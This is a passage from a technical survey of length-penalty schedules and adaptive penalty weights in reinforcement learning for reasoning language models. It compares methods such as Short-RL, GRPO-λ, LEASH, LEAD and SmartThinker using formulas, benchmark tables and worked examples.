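$$R_{\text{len}}(i)=\begin{cases}0.5 & \text{if } i \text{ is right and } \ell_i\le \ell_{\min}+\tau_\ell,\\ \lambda_i & \text{if } i \text{ is right and } \ell_i> \ell_{\min}+\tau_\ell,\\ 0 & \text{if } i \text{ is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

The score $\lambda_i$ has the same formula as before, but $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ now come from the right answers only. The tolerance $\tau_\ell$ is the number of extra tokens a right answer can use before it loses any reward. A stability switch turns the whole term on for a batch only if

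$$\text{acc} \ge \text{acc}_{\max}-\tau_{\text{acc}},$$

where $\text{acc}$ is the batch's accuracy and $\text{acc}_{\max}$ is the highest batch accuracy so far.

With a tolerance of 200 tokens, right answers of 500, 650, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens receive 0.5, 0.5, 0.17 and −0.5. The tolerance band also stops GRPO from magnifying trivial differences in length, because right answers within the band all receive 0.5. However, the score can drop sharply at the edge of the band. If a group has two right answers, of 500 and 700 tokens, both receive 0.5, but one more token in the longer answer would reduce its score to −0.5.

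Yuan and colleagues tried tolerances of 0, 100, 200 and 300 tokens. A tolerance of 0 gave the shortest responses but lowered accuracy. Accuracy was stable across the other three values, while length increased moderately.

Restricting the length reward to correct answers creates a kind of schedule, even if the stability switch is always on. The reward can compare lengths only in groups with at least two correct answers. With 8 independent rollouts per group, 19% of groups meet that condition when each rollout has a 10% chance of being correct, and nearly all do when the chance is 80%. Length pressure therefore grows as the model learns, sooner on easy prompts than on hard ones.

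### Results on logic puzzles and mathematics

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model, to solve logic puzzles involving two to eight people. They compared Short-RL with training that had no length penalty and with ordinary training followed by a second stage that added Kimi's reward.

| Method | Accuracy | Mean length over training | Final length |
|---|---|---|---|
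| No length penalty | 79% | 1,477 | 2,632 |
| Late Kimi penalty | 82% | 1,477 (first stage only) | 763 |
| Short-RL | 93% | 889 | 535 |

Short-RL produced shorter responses and was more accurate on every puzzle size. On eight-person puzzles, for example, accuracy rose from 70% without a penalty to 87%. The gains outside the training domain were smaller, with accuracy on AMC competition problems rising from 39.8% to 42.2%.

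The Kimi penalty started late, so it shortened the final model's responses but saved no tokens in the first stage of training. The practical reason not to wait until the end is that a penalty introduced partway through also reduces the compute needed for the remaining training.

The accuracy advantage nearly disappeared in mathematics. Yuan and colleagues added Short-RL to three existing training pipelines and tested the models on five benchmarks. One pipeline, DeepScaleR, starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from a stronger reasoner, while the other two start from Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives average accuracy and final response length.

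| Pipeline | No length penalty | Late Kimi penalty | Short-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 47.2%, 3,072 tokens | 46.8%, 1,678 tokens | 48.0%, 1,700 tokens |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 43.0%, 840 tokens | 43.3%, 621 tokens | 42.9%, 670 tokens |
| SimpleRL-Reason | 42.2%, 791 tokens | 42.8%, 601 tokens | 43.9%, 620 tokens |

These differences are so small that a few problems could reverse them. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points on that benchmark and 0.67 points in the five-benchmark average. In the DeepScaleR pipeline, the reported AIME scores correspond to 8 problems solved without a penalty, 7 with the late Kimi penalty and 9 with Short-RL. The averages over the other four benchmarks are 52.3% without a penalty, 52.7% with the late Kimi penalty and 52.5% with Short-RL, so excluding AIME moves the late Kimi penalty from last place to first. On SimpleRL-Reason, two AIME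 problems account for 1.3 of Short-RL's 1.7-point gain over ordinary training.

The maths results support Short-RL's claim to save computation. Mean response length over training fell by 33% on DeepScaleR, 11% on Open-Reasoner-Zero and 21% on SimpleRL-Reason, with little or no loss of accuracy. But runs with the Kimi penalty switched on late reached similar final lengths and accuracy, so these results provide little evidence that when the penalty starts affects the final model.

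### What the stability switch detects

The switch does not wait for accuracy to level off. A new record always turns the penalty on, so a model that improved with every batch would have the penalty from the first step. The following batch accuracies, invented for illustration, show the rule with a tolerance of 5 percentage points:

| Batch | Accuracy | Highest so far | Accuracy needed | Penalty |
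|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 15% | On |
| 2 | 26% | 26% | 21% | On |
| 3 | 19% | 26% | 21% | Off |
| 4 | 33% | 33% | 28% | On |
| 5 | 30% | 33% | 28% | On |
| 6 | 41% | 41% | 36% | On |

Accuracy doubles over these six batches, and the penalty is off for only one of them. The switch works partly by detecting drops in accuracy, and the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* describes it as a rule that deactivates the penalty if batch accuracy drops. Yuan and colleagues report that in the actual runs the penalty was frequently off early in training and came on more as accuracy stabilised, so batch accuracy must have fluctuated enough to keep falling below the threshold.

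Those fluctuations depend on batch size, so the same 5-point tolerance can switch the penalty on far more often in one setup than in another. The training settings list a batch size of 8 for the logic puzzles and 128 for DeepScaleR, with 8 rollouts per prompt in both. If the batch size counts prompts, that makes 64 and 1,024 rollouts per batch. If a model's true accuracy has stayed at 80% for 200 batches and rollouts are independent, the highest-scoring batch of 64 rollouts will typically have scored about 92%, and the penalty will be on in fewer than one batch in ten. With 1,024 rollouts, the highest score will be about 83%, and the penalty will be on in about nine batches out of ten.

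With small batches, the switch turns the penalty on more often again as accuracy nears 100%, because no batch can score higher than that. At a true accuracy of 95%, the penalty would be on in about 60% of batches. This may partly explain why the switch worked well on the logic puzzles, where accuracy became high, but it makes the rule hard to transfer to a task where accuracy levels off at 60%.

### How much of the gain comes from timing

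Kimi's reward gives the clearest sign that timing matters. Applying it from the first step on the logic puzzles caused a collapse, but applying the same formula after ordinary training left accuracy slightly higher and cut the final length from 2,632 tokens to 763. The training details omit the late stage's duration, so it may have ended before a slower collapse could develop.

This result may also be specific to length rewards that penalise long wrong answers. Early in training, many groups contain no right answer, and in those groups Kimi's reward only pushes the model towards shorter wrong answers. Such groups are less common later, when most answers are right. The delay may protect the model only from this pressure, which a length reward applied only to right answers would not create.

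The component ablation supports this reading. Yuan and colleagues trained versions of Short-RL with different combinations of its parts and tracked their accuracy on five-person puzzles. Restricting the reward to correct answers was enough to avoid the most severe collapse, even without the stability switch. Adding the tolerance band or the switch made training more stable, and the full method reached the highest accuracy. They report only training curves, with no table of final scores and no repeated seeds. Lee and colleagues also credit Short-RL's stability to the correct-only rule, though they consider the reason an open question. As described earlier, one of their own two runs with a correct-only bonus still collapsed, so the rule does not always prevent collapse.

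The accuracy-tolerance sweep is the most useful test of timing. Yuan and colleagues set $\tau_{\text{acc}}$ to 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 1.0 and held everything else fixed. At 0, the penalty applies only to batches that match or beat the record accuracy. At 1.0, it applies to every batch, because accuracy can't fall more than 100 points below the record. That setting is close to the constant arm of the four-arm comparison, with the same reward and weight but no timing rule. Larger tolerances gave shorter responses but could reduce accuracy. A tolerance of 0.05 worked well.

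This result favours the switch, but the final-weight hypothesis can also explain it. If the switch is on in 40% of batches, the average weight over training is 0.4 instead of 1, and a constant weight of 0.4 might give the same length and accuracy. The sweep does not include a constant weight of 0.4, or a penalty that turns on once at a fixed step and stays on. It also compares models whose responses differ in length, and its results appear in a plot without exact numbers.

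Short-RL also changes the reward for a right answer. When only one answer to a prompt is right, it receives the full 0.5 bonus, because there is no other right answer to compare it with. In the four-answer example above, the right answers receive an average bonus of 0.17. In the mathematics experiments, a right answer in the proper format receives 3 and a wrong one −0.5, so the bonus can widen the gap from 3.5 to 4.

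Under GRPO, the bonus cancels if all of a group's right answers receive it and all its wrong answers have the same score. The logic runs used REINFORCE++, which standardises advantages across the whole batch, so a lone right answer to a hard puzzle can count for more than the average right answer to an easy one. This could raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to length or timing. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) avoids the average bonus by applying Kimi's penalty only to right answers and centring it so that its mean in the group is zero. The group's total reward can then rise only if accuracy does, but the penalty on its own could still push the model to trade accuracy for brevity.

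The exploration hypothesis predicts that waiting to apply the penalty will avoid a loss of accuracy, but it doesn't explain the 14-point gain over training with no penalty. Besides the bonus, the response cap may have contributed to this gain. Without a penalty, responses averaged 2,632 tokens by the end of training under a 4,096-token cap, so some were probably cut off before reaching an answer. Counting the truncated responses in each run would test this.

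### Evidence for starting early and for starting late

A small experiment outside language-model reinforcement learning comes closer to isolating the effect of a warmup. In *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026), the network uses a variable number of processing steps per problem, and training penalizes each step. Without the penalty, the network solved 56.9% of problems. With a penalty of 0.001 and no warmup, its processing fell to 3.7 steps and it solved 3.8%. With the same penalty and a 20,000-step warmup, it used 11.4 steps and solved 57.0%.

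The two penalised versions had the same final weight, so the warmup appears to have changed which solution training reached, as the exploration hypothesis predicts. However, the no-warmup result comes from one seed, while the other two results are averages over three seeds. A small network trained on puzzles may also behave very differently from a language model that can already reason at length.

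Some evidence from language models suggests starting a length penalty early and relaxing it later, the reverse of Kimi's schedule. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tracked the correlation between length and correctness within each group during training with a length penalty. The correlation was negative at first, so favouring short responses also tended to favour correct ones. It then weakened, and continuing with the same pressure made the two goals less compatible. A larger penalty also reduced accuracy more for the same reduction in length.

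Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression*, tested the order directly. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned long reasoning from a stronger one. One stage of 400 steps taught it to be brief, by updating only on right answers and favouring the shorter ones. The other 400-step stage rewarded accuracy, sampled more varied responses and penalised only severe excess length. They ran the two stages in both orders:

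| Order | MATH | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 87.2%, 5,485 tokens | 84.6%, 1,909 tokens | 33.3%, 16,927 tokens |
| Accuracy first, then brevity | 83.6%, 1,089 tokens | 80.9%, 460 tokens | 30.0%, 3,763 tokens |
| Brevity first, then accuracy | 87.4%, 1,180 tokens | 87.2%, 586 tokens | 36.7%, 3,634 tokens |

Starting with brevity gave higher accuracy at similar final lengths. The AIME gap is only two problems, but the MATH and GSM8K gaps are large. Early compression did not permanently damage this model, since its final accuracy was at or above its starting level on all three benchmarks. A distilled model may be less vulnerable to such damage because it has already been trained on many long solutions, whereas other models still have to learn long reasoning.

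The two orders also end with different rewards. The brevity-first run spent its last 400 steps recovering accuracy, while the other run had no such period. A fair test of when to start the penalty would need a recovery stage in both runs. The experiment still gives good evidence that training history affects length. Accuracy training left MATH responses at 5,135 tokens when it came first, but at 1,180 when it followed the brevity stage. If the model always moved quickly to the length favoured by its current reward, the two lengths would have been roughly the same, though 400 steps may have been too few for it to get there.

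How quickly responses shorten may matter as well as when the penalty starts. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) reports that very rapid shortening cuts reasoning paths before the model has adjusted to them, which impairs exploration and accuracy. Length can also fall for reasons other than the penalty. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) notes that length often rises and then falls during reinforcement learning, and that a low response cap can favour short outputs whatever the length reward. If a developer turns on a penalty just as length peaks, some of the decline would probably have happened anyway, and measuring how much requires the arm with no auxiliary term.

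### Warming up a preference for short reasoning

A warmup can also apply to a choice between short and long reasoning. In *Adaptive Deep Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use short chains of reasoning on easy problems and long ones on hard problems. For each prompt, they instructed the model to produce half its rollouts in each style. If its accuracy with short chains exceeded a threshold, a correct answer earned 1.5 with a short chain and 1 with a long one. On harder prompts, they reversed these rewards. Wrong answers earned −1.

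They worried that one style would take over while the model's preferences were still unstable. The short-chain reward on easy prompts therefore starts at 1, level with the long-chain reward, and rises gradually to its target. Their equation does not match this description. It gives the reward at step $T$ as

$$1 + 0.5\,\frac{T}{T_{\text{warmup}}} \quad\text{for } T<T_{\text{warmup}},$$

and as 1 from $T_{\text{warmup}}$ onwards. For a warmup of 100 steps, the short-chain reward would be 1.25 at step 50 and 1.495 at step 99, then drop back to 1 at step 100. The preference would disappear just when it should reach full strength. The second value is probably a misprint for 1.5, but anyone reusing the formula should check.

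Their reason for warming up the short-chain reward also fits poorly with one of their own measurements. They say short chains predominate at the beginning of training, but after supervised fine-tuning, the model used long reasoning on 92.9% of test problems when they did not specify a style. The two observations may come from different problems or training runs.

Training used GRPO, which divides reward differences within a group by the group's standard deviation. On prompts that the model always solves, the preference for short answers therefore also takes full effect as soon as the warmup gives it any weight. For example, if eight correct answers are short and eight are long, the short ones have an advantage of 1 and the long ones −1, whether their rewards differ by 0.005 or 0.5. This example leaves out the separate length penalty on long responses.

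The final model scored 89.2% on MATH-500 with an average of 2,486 tokens, compared with 91.2% and 3,631 tokens for the version fine-tuned on long reasoning. The whole recipe therefore saves tokens on easier problems. Wang and colleagues don't report the warmup's length or an ablation without it, so the warmup's contribution is unknown.

Limiting the size of the length reward is an alternative to delaying it. According to *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, the Light-R1 recipe limits the reward for shorter correct answers so that length doesn't collapse early.

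### Choosing a fixed step or a trigger

A fixed step works best for repeated runs with the same model, data and batch size, because every run gets the same treatment and matching controls are easy to build. A trigger is more useful for a new model or dataset, where the developer does not yet know when accuracy will level off. The developer can use one pilot run without a length penalty to choose the step for later runs.

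The first task is to choose what the trigger measures. In BINGO, Liu and colleagues calculate the slope of recent batch accuracy as

$$k=\frac{\sum_t (t-\bar t)(\text{acc}_t-\overline{\text{acc}})}{\sum_t (t-\bar t)^2},$$

where the bars denote averages over the chosen window of steps. This responds to a plateau, which Short-RL's comparison with the maximum does not.

The slope of the accuracy curve can also be close to zero at the very start of training, when the model solves almost no problems, so the rule should require a minimum rise in accuracy. Batch accuracy is misleading if the prompts become harder during training, as they did under the curriculum in *Kimi k1.5*. In that case, accuracy on a fixed set of held-out problems is a better measure.

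In this invented example, each step uses 128 prompts with 8 rollouts each, and the developer averages accuracy over blocks of 20 steps. The length penalty starts when accuracy is at least 10 percentage points above its starting value of 42% and its slope over the last five blocks has been below 0.02 percentage points per step for two blocks in a row.

| Block ending at step | Accuracy | Slope (points per step) |
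|---|---|---|
| 80 | 58.0% | |
| 100 | 60.0% | |
| 120 | 61.5% | |
| 140 | 62.0% | |
| 160 | 62.5% | 0.055 |
| 180 | 62.4% | 0.029 |
| 200 | 62.6% | 0.013 |
| 220 | 62.5% | 0.006 |

At step 220, for example, the five accuracies, measured 20 steps apart, are 62.0, 62.5, 62.4, 62.6 and 62.5. The slope is $[40(62.5-62.0)+20(62.6-62.5)]/4000$, or about 0.006. The slope is below 0.02 at steps 200 and 220, so the penalty starts at step 221. Short-RL's rule with a 5-point tolerance would never have turned the penalty off during these blocks, because accuracy never falls 5 points below its highest value so far.

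Averaging over blocks matters because the slope is sensitive to noise. With block averages, its standard error is about 0.005 to 0.015 points per step, depending on how much the prompts vary in difficulty. A slope fitted to ten individual batches would have a standard error of at least 0.17, more than eight times the threshold, so the trigger would fire more or less at random.

Once the trigger fires, it should normally stay on. If it can switch off again, the average weight depends on how noisy accuracy is, which makes the run hard to compare with a constant penalty. The final weight also needs a maximum. BINGO's linearly growing penalty has none, so a longer run ends with a stronger penalty. (Rules that keep adjusting the weight need separate treatment, since they have no single starting time.)

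A drop detector is still useful as a separate safety rule. In the example, accuracy averaged 62.4% over the five blocks before the penalty began. The developer might turn the penalty off if accuracy stays below 60.4%, two points below that average, for two blocks. A fixed threshold is safer than one based on a running maximum, which one lucky batch can raise for the rest of the run. Turning the penalty off is more reliable than halving its weight, which may do little under GRPO.

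Later runs can switch on the length penalty at a fixed step, 221. If pilots with different seeds trigger it at steps 181, 221 and 261, the middle value is a reasonable choice, and the other two can be tested as alternatives. One comparison run should apply the same reward and weight from the first step. If it reaches the same accuracy at the same final length, the delay has no benefit. With 1,024 rollouts per step and responses 1,300 tokens longer without the penalty, each 100 steps of delay uses about 133 million extra tokens.

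## Letting accuracy or length set the penalty

BINGO uses batch accuracy to trigger the length penalty, which then grows at a preset rate. A feedback rule instead adjusts the penalty's weight throughout training, using the latest accuracy, response length or spread of rewards, so developers don't have to guess the right weight beforehand.

Some of these rules change one coefficient over time for every prompt, while others give prompts in the same batch different penalties. A method that penalises hard prompts less could beat a constant weight even if timing made no difference, so rules that change a shared coefficient are the cleanest tests of scheduling. The two types do overlap, since a rule that penalises length only on prompts the model solves reliably may apply to more prompts as the model improves.

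### Gates based on each prompt's success rate

GRPO-λ, the method proposed in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, ranks the groups in each batch by their share of right answers and applies a length penalty only to the top 20%. In those groups, a right answer of length $\ell_i$ receives

$$r_i = 1 - 0.2\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell_i - m}{s}\right),$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the right answers' lengths and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. A right answer of average length gets 0.9, and one that is two standard deviations longer gets 0.82. Wrong answers get 0. The other 80% of groups use the correctness reward alone.

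The experiments trained Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy | Length relative to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 100% |
| No length penalty | 82.3% | 98% |
| Penalty on every group, stopped before collapse | 81.9% | 55% |
| Penalty on every group, same steps as GRPO-λ | 68.5% | 10% |
| GRPO-λ | 83.4% | 53% |

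GRPO-λ presents its gate as a response to low accuracy, but the gate ranks groups by accuracy and penalizes the top fifth of the batch however badly the model is doing. It therefore chooses which prompts get the penalty without changing how many do. Restricting the penalty to a fifth of the batch controls length pressure in a way that a small weight often cannot, because the highest-ranked groups are the most likely to contain only correct answers, and in those groups GRPO cancels the weight.

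The gate may only have delayed the collapse. With the penalty on every group, accuracy began to fall after about 40 steps, while GRPO-λ was still stable at step 100. If the collapse depends on how much penalty has accumulated, penalising a fifth of the groups might postpone it to around step 200. However, a result on the AMC 2023 competition problems suggests a real improvement. GRPO-λ reached about 94% accuracy with roughly 5,000 tokens, while the ungated run needed about 7,000. A control that penalised a random 20% of groups would show whether the choice of prompts mattered.

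*Learning When to Stop* gives shorter right answers more reward when the share of right answers in a group reaches a fixed cutoff, and gives longer ones more when it doesn't. The experiments set the cutoff at 100%, so a single wrong answer in a group was enough to favour longer reasoning.

The coefficients were 0.0001 for the penalty and 0.1 for the bonus on longer answers. The penalty still matters because it applies only in groups where every answer is right, so dividing by the standard deviation scales it back up. For four evenly spaced lengths, the longest answer has an advantage of −1.34 if the constant added to the standard deviation is tiny, and −0.36 if that constant is 0.0001. This constant, which most developers never look at, could therefore change the length pressure nearly fourfold.

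The model was Llama 3.2 1B, trained to reason in hidden states instead of written words. One version shortened its reasoning by 53% with about the same accuracy (49.7% before, 50.1% after). Another shortened its reasoning by 62%, and its accuracy fell from 51.4% to 48.1%. Neither version's maximum reasoning length increased, so the bonus did not lead to unusually long attempts at hard problems. No run used a constant penalty.

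*Apriel-Reasoner* replaces the on-off gate with a length penalty that, for right answers, is multiplied by the group's solve rate, the share of its rollouts that are right. The penalty applies only near the response cap, and wrong answers always receive it in full. Without the scaling, a right answer that finishes just before the cap would lose its entire reward of 1 and score no better than a short wrong answer. With it, the same answer keeps 0.75 at a solve rate of 25% and 0.25 at a solve rate of 75%. The penalty therefore triples as the solve rate rises, without a preset schedule.

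The resulting 15-billion-parameter model scored higher on four benchmarks than the model it started from, and its outputs were 30–50% shorter. The training also covered five kinds of task, so these gains don't isolate the effect of the scaling.

### Coefficients that follow accuracy

Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*, let accuracy set a single coefficient for all prompts. The penalty increases when accuracy is high and relaxes when accuracy drops. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, describe it as a penalty that evolves during training to prevent both over- and under-compression. A simple rule of this kind is

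$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_t + \eta\,(\mathrm{acc}_t - \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ref}})\bigr),$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty coefficient, $\eta$ is a step size and $\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference accuracy. With a reference of 60%, a step size of 0.5 and a starting coefficient of 0.2, batch accuracies of 66%, 63% and 55% would move the coefficient to 0.230, 0.245 and 0.220.

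Adding up small changes makes the rule fairly tolerant of noise. Suppose batch accuracy has a random error of 3 percentage points. Over 100 steps, independent errors would typically move the coefficient by $0.5 \times 0.03 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.15$, while a steady two-point surplus would move it by 1.0. Short-RL's switch lacks this averaging, though averaging doesn't solve the earlier problem of prompts that become harder during training.

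The reference accuracy matters more than the noise. The coefficient stops changing only when accuracy equals the reference, so if the reference is low, any later accuracy gains above it are traded for shorter responses. With a reference of 60%, a model that starts at 60% and could learn to reach 70% would face a growing penalty until its accuracy returned to 60%. *AALC* reduces this problem by raising its target as validation accuracy improves. If the reference is too high, the coefficient falls to zero.

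The accuracy figure must also exclude auxiliary rewards. If the rule used total reward with a format bonus of 0.5, a model that learned only the format would appear to improve by up to 0.5. The rule would then increase the length penalty even though the model was solving no more problems than before.

Accuracy is also a late signal, because it may fall only after the model has shortened its reasoning. If the exploration hypothesis is right, relaxing the penalty at that point can limit the damage but may not reverse it.

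### Holding average length to a target

Li, Ma and colleagues instead start from a target length. Their method, LEASH, aims to maximise correctness while keeping the average response length $\bar L$ at or below a target $L_{\text{target}}$. A standard way to handle such a constraint is to put a price on breaking it (the Lagrange multiplier, or dual variable). Training alternates between updating the model at the current price and updating the price itself:

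$$\lambda \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\lambda + \eta\left(\frac{\bar L}{L_{\text{target}}} - 1\right),\ 0,\ \lambda_{\max}\right).$$

For their smaller model, the target was 4,000 tokens, the starting coefficient 0.1, the step size 0.005 and the maximum 1. Responses in training began at around 9,000 tokens. The later lengths in this worked example are invented:

| Average length | Excess over target | Change in $\lambda$ | New $\lambda$ |
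|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 125% | +0.00625 | 0.10625 |
| 8,600 | 115% | +0.00575 | 0.11200 |
| 8,200 | 105% | +0.00525 | 0.11725 |

A response loses $\lambda$ times its own excess, and a response below the target gets no bonus. With $\lambda = 0.112$, a right answer of 12,000 tokens has an excess of 200% and scores $1 - 0.224 = 0.776$. A wrong answer already scores −1, the lowest reward the method allows, so in effect the penalty applies only to right answers.

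This update lags because the coefficient keeps rising as long as the average response length is above the target, so it peaks just as the model reaches the target. In the smaller model's run, the coefficient peaked at about step 150 and didn't approach zero until about step 450. By then the average response was about 2,000 tokens, half the target. At that length the coefficient falls by 0.0025 per step, so lowering it from 0.5 to zero would take 200 steps.

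Lag may not be the only reason for the overshoot. The penalty weight depends on the average length, but the penalty applies to each response above 4,000 tokens. By the end, nearly every response was within the target, which put the average well below it.

Li, Ma and colleagues also trained models with the coefficient fixed at its starting value. The table gives average accuracy and length on four sets of competition problems:

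| Model and target | Before training | Constant coefficient | Adaptive coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 4,000 tokens | 33.1%, 15,727 | 31.5%, 6,635 | 33.9%, 5,873 |
| 4B, 12,000 tokens | 75.5%, 19,553 | 73.5%, 15,953 | 74.6%, 14,428 |
| 4B, 8,000 tokens | 75.5%, 19,553 | 69.9%, 12,072 | 70.1%, 12,042 |

In the first two rows, the adaptive run produced shorter responses and was more accurate, so it did not gain one at the expense of the other. But each comparison tested only one constant penalty weight, and a different constant might have done as well. The advantage also did not carry over consistently to GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which test broader knowledge and reasoning. With the 12,000-token target, the constant run averaged 71.2% on them and the adaptive run 70.4%. The paper's text mistakenly credits the adaptive run with the constant run's gain of 1.3 points over the starting model.

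The 8,000-token target was too low. Both 4B runs lost more than five points of accuracy, which the controller could not detect because it measures only length. Li, Ma and colleagues suggest basing the target on either a fraction of the starting model's average length or the deployment token budget. Either way, a small pilot is needed to measure the loss in accuracy.

That setting used a step size of 0.05, ten times larger than the others. If training responses began near the benchmark average of 19,553 tokens, the coefficient would have reached its maximum of 1 within about a dozen steps, while the constant run stayed at 0.2. The two runs still finished within 30 tokens and 0.2 points of each other, which is consistent with GRPO-style normalisation cancelling much of the difference in weight.

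A large step size can also make length and penalty oscillate. Suppose that raising $\lambda$ by 0.01 eventually shortens responses by $k$% of the target, and that the model covers a fraction $a$ of the remaining distance at each step. For small changes near the target, the two quantities oscillate if

$$\eta > \frac{a}{4k}.$$

With $a = 0.02$ and $k = 1$ (invented values), the limit is 0.005. At a step size of 0.05, one full cycle would take about 210 steps. A shorter run might end mid-cycle and appear to have settled.

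*When Rewards Disagree* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of controller as a baseline for a 4-billion-parameter video-reasoning model. The coefficient started at 1, with a step size of 0.01 and a target of 2,500 tokens. Successive average lengths of 5,000, 4,000 and 2,000 tokens would move it to 1.010, 1.016 and 1.014. The update was based on length itself because the paper's length reward is flat below the target, so a controller based on that reward would have had no signal to lower the coefficient once every response was within the target.

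They also tested several constant weights. The task was to find the moment in a video that matches a description, and a prediction counts as correct if it overlaps the true interval sufficiently:

| Length weight | Correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0 | 42.1% | 1,180 |
| Constant at 1 | 42.9% | 931 |
| Constant at 4 | 37.8% | 468 |
| One adaptive coefficient | 40.2% | 556 |
| Separate weights in each group | 43.4% | 579 |

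A straight line between the results for constant weights of 1 and 4 gives 38.8% at 556 tokens, slightly below the adaptive coefficient's result. The true curve for constant weights may bend above that line, and a run at a weight of about 3 would help show whether it does.

The last row is their own method, GRAB. It standardises the rewards in each group and chooses the weights that make their weighted sum vary least, which gives more weight to a reward that conflicts with the others. They tuned the adaptive baseline's target so that both methods ended at similar lengths, and GRAB was 3.2 points more accurate. Adjusting weights for each prompt therefore seems to help more here than adjusting one coefficient over time. But GRAB also changes the format and task weights, so the gain may not come from the length weight alone.

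### Weights based on reward statistics

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEAD*, set the weights from how much each reward varies and how far it is from its maximum. For reward $k$, with batch mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, the score is

$$\Psi_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{|\mu_k|}\left(1 - \frac{\mu_k - \min_k}{\max_k - \min_k}\right),$$

where $\min_k$ and $\max_k$ are the lowest and highest values the reward can take. Each reward's new weight is its share of the total score. LEAD standardises the rewards separately, as GDPO does.

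Suppose correctness averages 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.49, and a length reward between −1 and 1 averages 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their scores are 0.327 and 0.025, so length gets a weight of 0.07. To smooth out noisy batches, LEAD moves only 5% of the way to the new weight at each step. If the length weight starts at 0.5, the first update lowers it to 0.479. LEAD also keeps the correctness weight at or above 0.3, so that a run of misleading batches can't push it lower.

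The length weight fell from 0.5 to about 0.08 by step 50 and then stayed near 0.07. Smoothing alone could explain much of this drop. If the controller had computed a weight of 0.07 at every step from the start, the smoothed weight would have been 0.10 at step 50. The weight therefore followed something close to a simple decay schedule.

The table shows average accuracy and length on five mathematics benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

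| Weights (correctness : length) | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.9% | 9,213 |
| Constant 1:0 | 50.6% | 3,141 |
| Constant 4:1 | 52.7% | 4,013 |
| Constant 2:1 | 52.2% | 3,586 |
| Adaptive | 53.4% | 3,714 |

LEAD's length reward targets the average length of the model's own correct answers to each problem and penalises both shorter and longer answers. The adaptive run beat the 4:1 ratio by 0.6 points, which is less than the 0.9-point standard deviation in LEAD's accuracy across three training seeds. The run with no length reward produced the shortest responses, so the 4,000-token response cap must account for much of the compression. On a 7-billion-parameter model, LEAD cut length from 6,631 tokens to 4,417, but accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.2%.

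The model can also earn this length reward without becoming more concise. If all its right answers to a problem are 3,000 tokens long, they all match the target and earn the maximum. The controller would then lower the weight on length as though the answers had become concise. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this risk and looked for it in a related run. Among groups with at least four right answers, 2.5% had an average length of 2,000 tokens or more and a spread of 10% or less. That is reassuring for that run, although the check can't show how short the answers could have been.

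Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, use each group's statistics to limit the penalty. They estimate the length at which answers to a prompt are most likely to be right, then penalise right answers only for tokens beyond it. If $e_i$ is the number of excess tokens (zero for wrong answers), $\bar e$ its average over the group and $p$ the share of right answers, the coefficient is

$$\lambda = \frac{1-p}{\max_i e_i - \bar e}.$$

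This is the largest value that keeps every right answer's advantage from becoming negative. The earlier group had right answers of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens and three wrong answers. If the estimated best length is 2,000 tokens, the right answers exceed it by 0, 500 and 2,000, so the coefficient is about 0.00032 and they earn 1, 0.84 and 0.37. The group's mean reward is also 0.37, so the longest right answer has an advantage of exactly zero, and the update neither encourages nor directly discourages it.

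When every answer is right, the coefficient is zero, so there is no length penalty. GRPO-λ instead concentrates the penalty on the prompts with the highest success rates. Both methods had better reported accuracy than a constant penalty, so these results don't show whether prompts the model has mastered should get a length penalty.

SmartThinker improved average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks at every model size tested:

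| Model | Before training | SmartThinker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 60.7%, 9,980 tokens | 61.9%, 5,169 tokens |
| 4B | 88.5%, 13,040 tokens | 89.0%, 7,747 tokens |
| 7B | 73.1%, 8,463 tokens | 74.5%, 5,382 tokens |

With a fixed coefficient, the 1.5B model scored 57.5%, but its responses were also shorter, averaging 3,644 tokens, so some of the 4.4-point gap may reflect length. ThinkPrune-4k, a released model trained with a 4,000-token cap, scored 61.0% with 4,802 tokens in the same evaluation, which suggests a smaller advantage at similar length.

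In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two rules, mainly on Qwen3-8B, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. One rule checks whether a new checkpoint offers a combination of the three that earlier checkpoints do not match, then multiplies the total reward by a number between 0.5 and 2 that is higher for greater progress.

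The multiplier scales every term equally, so it does not change the balance between accuracy and length. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the multiplier has no effect at all. Lu and colleagues report that, under GRPO, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% with weights that favoured accuracy but fell from 83.2% to 82.5% with equal weights. If their runs used this division, these differences must have come from something else, such as random variation between runs. The measure of progress can also be exploited, since a checkpoint with shorter but less accurate answers can count as an advance.

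Their other rule does change the balance. For each objective it calculates a gradient $g_i$, the direction in which the model's parameters should move to improve that objective. It then updates the weight according to

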